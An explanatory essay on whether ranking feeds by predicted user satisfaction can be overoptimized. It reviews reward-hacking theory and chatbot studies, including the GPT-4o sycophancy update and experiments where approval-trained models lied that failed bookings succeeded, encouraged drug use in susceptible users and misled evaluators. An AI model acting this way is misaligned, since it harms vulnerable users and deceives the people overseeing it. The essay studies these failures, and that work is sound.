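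The X experiment is better evidence than the simulations that a ranked feed can change people. But both experiments tested feeds that rank largely by engagement, and they measured political attitudes, not what people want to watch. A change in opinion also doesn't mean that the system benefited from it. In experiments, language models trained on user approval have learned to manipulate users, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so it has more ways to influence someone than a feed that chooses among existing videos.

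### What creators learn to make

Rankings also change what creators make. Clementson argues that ranking rewards some messages and that creators learn from it which messages spread, which gradually changes the content available to everyone. A feed could therefore have little effect on anyone's beliefs within three months and still make the available content worse over several years.

The researchers Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier modeled creators who choose between improving quality and getting attention in ways that take less effort. In an example with invented numbers, a creator has 12 hours to make a video. A point of quality takes three hours, while a point of bait, such as a misleading thumbnail, takes one. Both attract clicks equally well, but each point of bait lowers the video's value to viewers by one point. If that value falls below zero, viewers stop coming.

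| How the creator spends 12 hours | Clicks | Rating | Value to viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points of quality | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 points of quality, 3 of bait | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 points of flattery | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 3.3 points of quality, 2 of flattery | 3.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |

If the platform ranks by clicks, the creator does best with three points each of quality and bait. She can't use bait alone because her viewers would leave, so she makes a fairly good video and then adds enough bait to cancel its value to viewers, because the bait attracts more clicks. Making bait more difficult would help viewers only if it changed the balance between quality and bait.

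If the platform ranks by ratings and viewers mark down misleading videos, time spent on bait gains the creator nothing. She therefore puts all 12 hours into quality, and the value to viewers rises from 0 to 4. The fan with the misleading Wimbledon thumbnail would have a reason to find some footage or change the title.

There is some evidence that more honest ratings can improve a market. Filippas and colleagues describe a study by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl of what happened when eBay stopped sellers from answering a bad rating with one of their own. Ratings became more informative, and buyers became more satisfied. But viewers often can't tell whether a video is accurate, while eBay buyers can usually tell whether the right item has arrived in good condition.

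Satisfaction ranking has the same problem as click ranking if creators can find a quick way to raise ratings without raising value. In the table, the quick way is flattery, which takes one hour per point. Viewers enjoy flattery, so it raises the rating, but they discover it only once they are watching, so it doesn't attract clicks. A creator who cares only about her rating would spend all 12 hours on flattery and score 12, three times what she could score through quality.

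Flattery could even do more damage than bait. A creator who uses bait also has to offer some quality, because viewers who notice that they have been misled will leave, whereas viewers who enjoy flattery without noticing it have no reason to. But they would still have to click first, and since platforms combine ratings with engagement, a video that nobody opens wouldn't be shown widely.

The damage also depends on how much flattery can raise a rating. If the limit is two points, the creator spends two hours on flattery and ten on quality, and viewers keep most of the value. The chatbot experiments suggest that the limit is modest, since sycophancy raised quality ratings only slightly. But when many creators offer similar quality, a small advantage can decide who appears at the top of the feed, which gives the others a reason to flatter too.

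Creators can't see individual survey answers, so they will probably take longer to learn what raises ratings than what raises clicks, though they can still see which videos reach a large audience. In some subjects, creators can also more easily win high ratings without making good videos. Viewers can tell that a recipe is bad once they cook it, but those who watch political commentary that flatters their side may never have a reason to lower their rating.

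## What strong optimization does to an imperfect satisfaction model

The harder a platform searches for high scores, the more often it finds posts that users rate more highly than they should. But strong optimization doesn't always make a learned satisfaction model fail. In some simple models, users keep gaining however widely the platform searches. In others, they end up worse off than if the platform had picked posts at random, even though the predictions look excellent in ordinary tests.

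### When searching harder always helps

Suppose that predicted satisfaction (Ŝ) and user value (V) jointly follow a bell curve across the available posts, with a correlation of r. If both are in standard deviations (SD) from their averages, then

V = r × Ŝ + e

where e is everything about a post's value that the prediction misses. In this model, e averages zero at every level of Ŝ. So when a platform picks the post with the highest prediction out of n random posts, e makes no difference on average, and

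average value of the chosen post = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Candidates (n) | Average prediction for the chosen post, m(n) | Average value if r = 0.12 | Average value if r = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

On average, the chosen post is worse than its score suggests, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. This shrinks the gain from optimization, but as long as the correlation r between predicted and true satisfaction is positive, a wider search never makes users worse off on average. A hundred times as many candidates only about doubles the benefit, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) similarly concludes that if a proxy's only flaw is independent, normally distributed noise added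 to the true value, the expected true value always rises with the proxy.

### Why the more direct measure can lose

The two correlations in the table come from comparing satisfaction with engagement. If observing value and predicting that observation each add independent error, the correlation between prediction and value is the product of the correlations at the two steps.

| Target | Prediction and observation | Observation and value | Prediction and value |
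|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Engagement | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

In this example, a survey answer is twice as good a guide to value as engagement is. But ranking by predicted satisfaction gives users only half as much value as ranking by engagement, because survey answers are much harder to predict. The two rankings would give equal value if predicted satisfaction had a correlation of 0.4 with the survey answers, which is about what Meta's figures for Reels imply.

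Three of the four inputs are invented. The fourth, 0.2, comes from a single platform's report to the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It is low partly because individual ratings are erratic.

That noise makes the multiplication underrate surveys. It is unrelated to value, so it lowers both the 0.2 and the 0.6, and multiplying them counts it twice. Suppose the same people rated the same videos twice, their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.5, and the model predicts their lasting opinions. The right figure would then be 0.12 divided by 0.5, or 0.24, the same as for engagement. Engagement is noisy too, but correcting for that noise would change its figure less, because no model could predict very noisy behavior with a correlation of 0.8.

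A platform can also combine the two predictions. If they were unrelated to each other, with correlations with value of 0.12 and 0.24, the best combination would correlate with value at about 0.27. Even a weak satisfaction model can therefore improve a feed that already ranks by engagement.

### A few posts can spoil a good prediction

Bell curves rarely produce extreme values, and the reassuring result depends on this. Suppose instead that a post's predicted satisfaction is its quality plus its flattery, and that flattery harms the user:

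Ŝ = q + f

V = q − b × f

Here q is quality, f is flattery, and b is the harm each point of flattery does. The satisfaction model predicts exactly how users will rate each post, so the whole problem lies in the ratings.

If q and f are independent and have equal variance, Ŝ and V correlate positively whenever b is below 1. If b is 0.5 and both q and f follow bell curves, the correlation is 0.32, and the post with the highest Ŝ out of 1,000 has an average V of about 1. Ranking by Ŝ partly selects for flattery, but users still gain on average.

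Suppose that flattery is rare but sometimes extreme. Out of every 100,000 posts, about 100 have a flattery of 10, one has a flattery of 40, and the rest have none. Quality still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and b is still 0.5. The correlation between predicted satisfaction and value is now 0.88, far higher than any platform has reported for its survey predictions. The average post has a value of about zero.

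| Candidates | Predicted satisfaction of the top post | Value of the top post |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 14.2 | −5.1 |

With 10 or 100 candidates, the pool usually contains no flattering posts, and the platform picks a good one. With 1,000, the pool contains at least one flattering post about 64% of the time, and that post ranks first regardless of its quality. An accuracy check on 1,000 random posts would include only about one such post, so the platform would see little reason to worry. Strong optimization did no harm in the earlier model, where the correlation was only 0.12, but it does a great deal here, where the correlation is 0.88. The platform therefore can't tell much about the top of a large pool from how well predictions match value on ordinary posts.

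*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when such failures occur. It treats a proxy as the true value plus an error, and its results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially. In one of its models, error and value are independent, and a system accepts only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. If the error has a much heavier tail than value does, the average value of accepted outputs eventually falls back to that of a random output. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value keeps growing without bound.

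Even in this model's bad case, optimization is useless rather than harmful. In the flattery example, it does harm because error and value aren't independent. Flattery raises a post's score while lowering its value. Whether strong optimization makes a satisfaction model useless or dangerous therefore depends on whether the posts it overrates are ordinary or bad for people.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result either if they depend on value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the proxy is exact for items of very high or very low value but has large random errors for average ones. The errors cancel out overall, but as the threshold rises, nearly all the items that pass it are average ones whose errors raised their scores, so the gain in value shrinks to nothing. A satisfaction model might behave this way if viewers agreed about brilliant and terrible videos but rated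 mediocre ones erratically.

Kwa and colleagues note that a proxy with an upper limit prevents the catastrophe in their setting. Many satisfaction models already have a limit, since they predict a probability between 0 and 1. But the limit offers less protection in a feed that ranks by the prediction alone, because squeezing the scores into a smaller range leaves the same post at the top.

### Running out of easy gains

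Optimization can also start to do harm because a feed has limited space, even if no post is extreme. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of these four quantities, but limited attention and screen space mean that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only the first two because they are easier to measure.

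Suppose the feed starts out chronological, with plenty of diversity and well-being. The starting amounts below are invented, and for simplicity none of the four can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

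Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the feed starts with too little revenue and engagement quality. Past the best balance, the resulting losses in diversity and well-being outweigh any further gains. By the end, the feed is worse than it was before optimization.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with any fixed proxy that omits something the designer cares about, and that the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large. The proof relies on three main assumptions. The system must keep optimizing until it reaches the highest possible proxy score. Everything valuable must compete for limited resources, so that trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile. Finally, something the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss.

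Of the theorem's assumptions, competition is the most open to doubt for a satisfaction model. Survey answers don't directly measure accuracy, but accuracy only suffers if inaccurate posts get better ratings. Views of misinformation fell in Facebook's 15-day test on political posts, so accuracy and ratings can improve together, as revenue and utility do early in the example. The theorem describes what happens once these joint gains run out, and a short test of a modest change can't show how much more optimization that would take.

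Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turning point geometrically. They represent each way of running a system as a point in a space whose flat walls are the limits of what the system can do. The proxy and the true objective each rise steadily in one direction. If those directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true objective at first. When the system reaches a wall, it has to move along it, and this new direction may lower the true objective while the proxy keeps rising.

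In 30,400 simulations with small artificial tasks, such as crossing a grid to a goal, increasing optimization of a proxy made performance on the true objective rise and then fall 19.3% of the time. The researchers generated both objectives at random and varied how different they were, so the percentage isn't an estimate for recommenders. But the simulations show that optimizing a flawed proxy often causes no decline, even at the strongest optimization they tried.

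They also derive a rule for stopping before the true objective declines. The system stops once each further unit of change raises the proxy by less than a threshold, which depends on the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true objective. With a correct limit on the angle, the rule prevented every decline in their simulations, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the task. If the limit is too low, the rule may fail to prevent declines.

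For a satisfaction model, nobody knows the angle, because nobody observes user value. Even if the angle were known, a rough analogy suggests that the rule would permit very little optimization. If a correlation of 0.12 were the cosine of the angle, the angle would be 83 degrees, and the system would have to stop as soon as its rate of improvement fell 1% below the maximum. The rule guards against the worst objective that the angle allows, so it would stop optimization even in the bell-curve model, where continuing would steadily increase user value.

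### Almost every proxy can go wrong somewhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is nearly impossible for an imperfect proxy to be unhackable, meaning that no change can raise the proxy while lowering the true value. A platform is therefore unlikely to find an imperfect proxy that is always safe to raise.

A satisfaction model can rank individual feeds correctly and still misrank a mixture of them. Suppose that three feeds, A, B and C, have true values of 3, 2 and 0, and average predicted satisfaction of 3, 1 and 0. Both measures put the feeds in the same order. If the platform shows A to half its users and C to the other half, the average is 1.5 on both measures. This mixture has higher predicted satisfaction than B but gives users less value.

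Skalse and colleagues prove that once a system can use any such mixture, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every option exactly as the true objective does or gives every option the same score. If the system must choose from a fixed, finite list, other unhackable proxies always exist, but a model trained on survey answers won't necessarily be one.

The definition is so strict that a model fails it by misordering a single pair of options, however unlikely anyone is to try them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem is therefore good evidence that no practical satisfaction model is safe under every possible change, but weak evidence about what any particular feed will do.

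*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking in a way that is closer to what a platform would worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true objective under the system's existing behavior, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces something worse than that behavior. If the existing behavior is picking posts at random, hacking occurs in the flattery example with 1,000 candidates but not in the bell-curve model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that, under its assumptions, the proxies its method corrects with human feedback can't be hackable.

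Small errors can matter more in systems that plan ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it gives the system one-twentieth of that reward for each move it spends at an intermediate step. If the goal is worth 100 and each attempt takes 1,000 moves, pursuing it earns 0.1 per move, while waiting at the intermediate step earns 5, so the system stays there forever.

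For someone learning Spanish from videos, enjoying a lesson is partly a means to speaking the language. A recommender that planned months ahead and gave some credit for each pleasant lesson could keep her on beginner videos. The researchers designed their example to produce a severe failure, though. A recommender that chooses only the next video has less opportunity to keep a learner at that level.

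### Measuring the turning point

Overoptimization occurs when raising a proxy further lowers the thing it stands for. The best-known measurement of it comes from work on language models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use its scores to improve a chatbot. The reward model is much like a platform's satisfaction model, which is trained on survey answers.

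Measuring the harm directly would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues simulated the human. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. Then they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

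The experiments optimized replies for the smaller reward model's score in two ways. With best-of-n, the language model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring replies.

To measure how far the output had moved from the original model's, they used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the system favors replies that used to be rare. Its unit here is the nat. For best-of-n,

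KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of KL, and α and β are constants fitted to the data, these formulas describe the gold scores:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In both, α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly it fades. As optimization pressure increases, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, which occurs when the system produces kinds of replies that were not in the reward model's training data.

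The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula implies that the gain declines slowly after its peak. If the peak were at 1,000 replies, picking the best of 60,000 would keep about 91% of the peak gain, and the gain would reach zero only at around 50 billion replies, which is far beyond the range they tested.

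Reward models that were larger or trained on more data reached higher peaks and declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize more. Platforms that collect thousands of survey answers a day may therefore be able to postpone the decline, though videos may require quite different amounts of data.

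In the experiment, the gold model measures how far a prediction drifts from the judgments it was trained to predict, which corresponds to the gap between Ŝ and users' actual answers. It doesn't measure whether those judgments were good for anyone, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. In the flattery example, every prediction is right, so a gold model that stood in for the raters would show no error, and more data and bigger models wouldn't fix the problem.

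Later work has mostly revised the explanation for the decline. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two public reward models were consistent with light tails. According to their theorem, light-tailed errors that are independent of a reply's true value shouldn't cause a decline, yet Gao and colleagues had found one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and value are dependent, so that replies with large errors also tend to be bad. But they couldn't search every possible reply for extreme scores, and OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

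They also showed that keeping KL small isn't a reliable safeguard. If errors are heavy-tailed, a system can raise its average score without limit by very occasionally producing a wildly overrated reply, while its typical output barely changes and is no better than before. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing KL had about the same effect as stopping training early.

Declines are much more common in some settings than in others. Karwowski and colleagues found a decline in about a fifth of their simulations. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and others in which optimizing hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Strongly optimizing a flawed proxy thus causes a decline often enough to plan for, but not always.

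### How hard a feed pushes

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the optimization pressure in a feed. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates amounts to 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. The 1,000 is only an illustration, and the result depends on which items count as candidates.

| Selection | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| A random one of the top 10 out of 1,000 | about 4.3 |
| The best of 1,000 | 5.9 |
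| The best of 60,000, the widest search by Gao and colleagues | 10.0 |
| The best of 10 million | 15.1 |

Optimization pressure is lower if the user scrolls through ten posts instead of seeing only the top one, or if Ŝ is only a small part of the ranking score. It is higher if an earlier stage chose the 1,000 candidates using similar predictions.

By these numbers, an ordinary feed falls within or near the range where researchers have seen overoptimization in language models. Whether the feed has passed its own peak depends on α and β, which nobody has published for a satisfaction model in a feed. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

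Choosing among existing posts limits the damage in a way KL doesn't measure. When a feed picks the best of n random candidates, the chance that it picks a particular kind of post is at most n times that kind's share of the pool. If one post in a million is dangerously overrated, picking the best of 1,000 candidates will show such a post at most once in 1,000 picks on average. If nobody has made a post with a flattery of 40, the feed can't show one. A language model under training has no such limit, because it can learn to write things that hardly ever appeared before.

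The protection is weak when harmful posts aren't so rare. In the flattery example, one such post in 1,000 was enough to make the top-scoring post of 1,000 worse than a random choice. Evidence from a real feed also hints that posts at the very top can differ from the rest. According to a 2020 internal Facebook analysis summarized by Cunningham and colleagues, posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" and more likely to be rated "bad for the world". But that feed ranked posts mainly by engagement, and reach also depends on factors such as an account's follower count. There seems to be no public analysis of the posts with the highest predicted satisfaction.

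### When the pool itself changes

If a platform trains its candidate generator to nominate posts with high predicted satisfaction, as Google did, the next pool will already contain more posts that the model overrates. Picking the best of 1,000 twice in succession is roughly equivalent to picking the best of a million, or 12.8 nats.

Retraining on new survey answers corrects predictions that have drifted away from what users say. Gao and colleagues estimate that the benefit of collecting new judgments during training grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10 rounds to 100 would help as much as going from 1 to 10. They derived this from their formula using simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

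However, asking users the same question again doesn't correct a flaw in the question. If users enjoy flattery, they will keep rating it highly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that outcomes in their example can keep improving if the designer updates the proxy often enough, each time choosing to measure the things that matter most at that point. But this requires someone to notice what the feed now lacks, and the system must not waste resources or move faster than the designer can respond.

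Creators also adapt, so overrated posts become more common. If flattering posts became ten times as common in the earlier example, the value of the top-ranked post out of 100 candidates would fall from 1.8 to about −2.3. This would happen even though the number of candidates stayed the same and the satisfaction model still predicted every rating correctly.

Generated content could remove most of the remaining protection. A creator who uses AI to write 1,000 versions of a post and publishes the one most likely to score well has already applied 5.9 nats of optimization pressure before the feed ranks anything. Creators currently have to guess the satisfaction model's scores, but a platform that generated its own posts could train the generator directly on those scores. This would be much like training a chatbot on user approval.

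## Systems trained hard on user approval

Chatbot developers already train language models on people's ratings, much as a platform that ranks by predicted satisfaction would train its ranking system. The models learn to write whatever earns approval. Chatbots therefore provide the clearest evidence of what happens when a system is trained hard on user approval, although not all of that evidence applies to feeds.

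### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined fresher data with changes to how ChatGPT remembered its users and how OpenAI used feedback. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes also favor replies that agree with them.

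OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The company judges such trials by users' thumbs ratings, their preferences between replies, and how much they use the chatbot. It was therefore judging the update partly by the same ratings it had trained the model to earn. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because trial users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

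By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and block a launch over behavior problems even when user trials looked good. In an account published earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily and let users personalize the chatbot more.

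OpenAI blames the thumbs ratings only in part. In its first account, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes in the update may have contributed. It said that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account gives results for the same update without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

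A live experiment on another chatbot shows the effect of approval more clearly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user will react to a reply with "Love", much as a satisfaction model predicts a survey answer. The researchers trained versions of the chatbot that gave this prediction no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight, then randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions increased with the weight, so a company that looked only at reactions would have launched the version with the heaviest weight. But when the researchers read the replies, they found that the chatbot had started to end conversations unnecessarily, particularly in that version, perhaps because people like to react to a warm goodbye with "Love".

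### Treating susceptible users differently

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot using only simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

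| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with a therapist-like chatbot | Supporting a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip, when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The user making the harmful choice, then enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
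| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot learned these behaviors within a few rounds, partly because the study used simulated users that rewarded harmful replies. The researchers also call the advice setting unrealistic.

A second experiment is more informative because only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations were susceptible. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% seemed independent and gave sensible ratings. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

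Harm to so few people is easy to miss. If someone checked 100 of these conversations at random, about two would involve susceptible users, and there is a 13% chance that none would. The chatbots trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training, and the one trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference.

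Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, however, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the chatbot's training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations it made the problem harder to see. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and instead asked questions such as whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful replies. The chatbot still learned to write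 them, because training on the borderline replies that passed the filter also made plainly harmful ones more likely.

The experiments involved no real people, so they can't show how many users would reward harmful replies. They do show that if a small group of such users exists, a model can learn through training to identify and exploit them. This doesn't require planning far ahead, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Preliminary attempts with up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

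### Convincing evaluators without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human judgments makes a model more accurate or just more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot against a reward model.

In one task, a language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbot replies. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

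The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training. Readers had the story in front of them and three minutes per question, while programmers had ten minutes per question.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
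| Story questions, similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more accurate, if at all. Readers had an error rate of 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The models' arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence that readers found more persuasive. Their programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

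A later check of the code casts doubt on how well these results represent ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. The language model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, even though it could gain little by answering correctly.

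Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They found a milder form of the same flaw in the programming task, where the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

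Wen's team defended the design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argued that real evaluators with little time can't check a long source either, and that many companies cut long texts in training.

The critics have the better case about well-run chatbot training, where a developer would normally let the reward model see the text in question. But the reply describes satisfaction surveys rather well, because the flaw in the experiment is normal for a feed. Viewers who rate a video about a dietary supplement haven't read the studies it cites either.

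Chandna and colleagues also separate feedback from paid raters, which Wen's experiment was about, from feedback from users. They accept that optimizing for user feedback has already misled people in real products. (Carroll is also one of the authors of the experiments with simulated users.)

### Sycophancy in newer models

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Optimizing replies harder for predicted preference increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

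In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later reexamined the question with a stricter definition of sycophancy. They counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. A language model judged which responses counted, and it matched the majority of human judges on 92% of a sample.

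They found that people's preference for agreement was weak and uneven. In a dataset that Sharma's team had also used, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the Community Alignment dataset, which draws on raters in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. In the remaining cases, both replies were equally agreeable.

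The datasets differed most when the user was in the wrong about a moral or personal matter. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whom researchers ask and what they ask them to judge. A platform that designs its survey carefully may therefore reward flattery less than one that counts spontaneous reactions.

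The researchers also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. The models' rates of undue agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some versions of Anthropic's Claude close to zero. The rates averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the sycophancy rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Personalization was one of the features OpenAI had promised after withdrawing its update, and in this test it made sycophancy worse.

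AI judges can cause the same problem as human raters. The researchers had a language model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such instructions agreed unduly 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for one trained on the opposite quality. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, undue agreement increased in some cases and decreased in others.

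Sycophancy is thus still unsolved, but it isn't inevitable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it often becomes more pronounced after preference training, the stage that is supposed to make models behave better. Yet the best models in Meta's test almost never agreed when they shouldn't have, so developers can evidently keep sycophancy very low on such a test. The test used artificial messages, and the newest models in it were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary conversations or later releases. A good average could also hide harm to a small group, as it did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

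### From chatbots to feeds

The most direct lesson for feeds comes from OpenAI's launch process. A platform can repeat OpenAI's mistake if it trains its ranking to please users and then tests it by asking whether they are pleased. The mistake may be harder to notice in a feed. Users can see when a chatbot praises a terrible idea, but if a feed starts to favor flattering commentary, each video still looks like something a person chose to make, and every user sees a different selection.

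Feeds usually combine predicted satisfaction with other terms, but this may not make them safer. GPT-4o became sycophantic even though thumbs ratings were only one of its several rewards. According to OpenAI, its main reward signal had kept sycophancy in check until other changes weakened that signal's influence. A second term protects users only if it is low when predicted satisfaction is misleadingly high. Watch time is low for a pleasant but empty video that people abandon, but probably not for a commentator who tells viewers for an hour that they are right.

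The finding about susceptible users partly applies to feeds. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on most of them. It has much more information about its users. The same is true of a feed, because a satisfaction model predicts how one particular person will rate an item. If someone with a gambling problem gives five stars to betting tips, the model can exploit him just by predicting his ratings correctly, without discovering a strategy.

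Sparse surveys slow this down. A platform that collects 5,000 answers a day would get about 100 from a group that makes up 2% of its users, and those would be spread over every subject the group watches. A chatbot developer that trains on thumbs ratings or reactions gets feedback from anyone who cares to click. Survey answers also come from users the platform picks at random, whereas people who click a thumb or a heart choose to respond and may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

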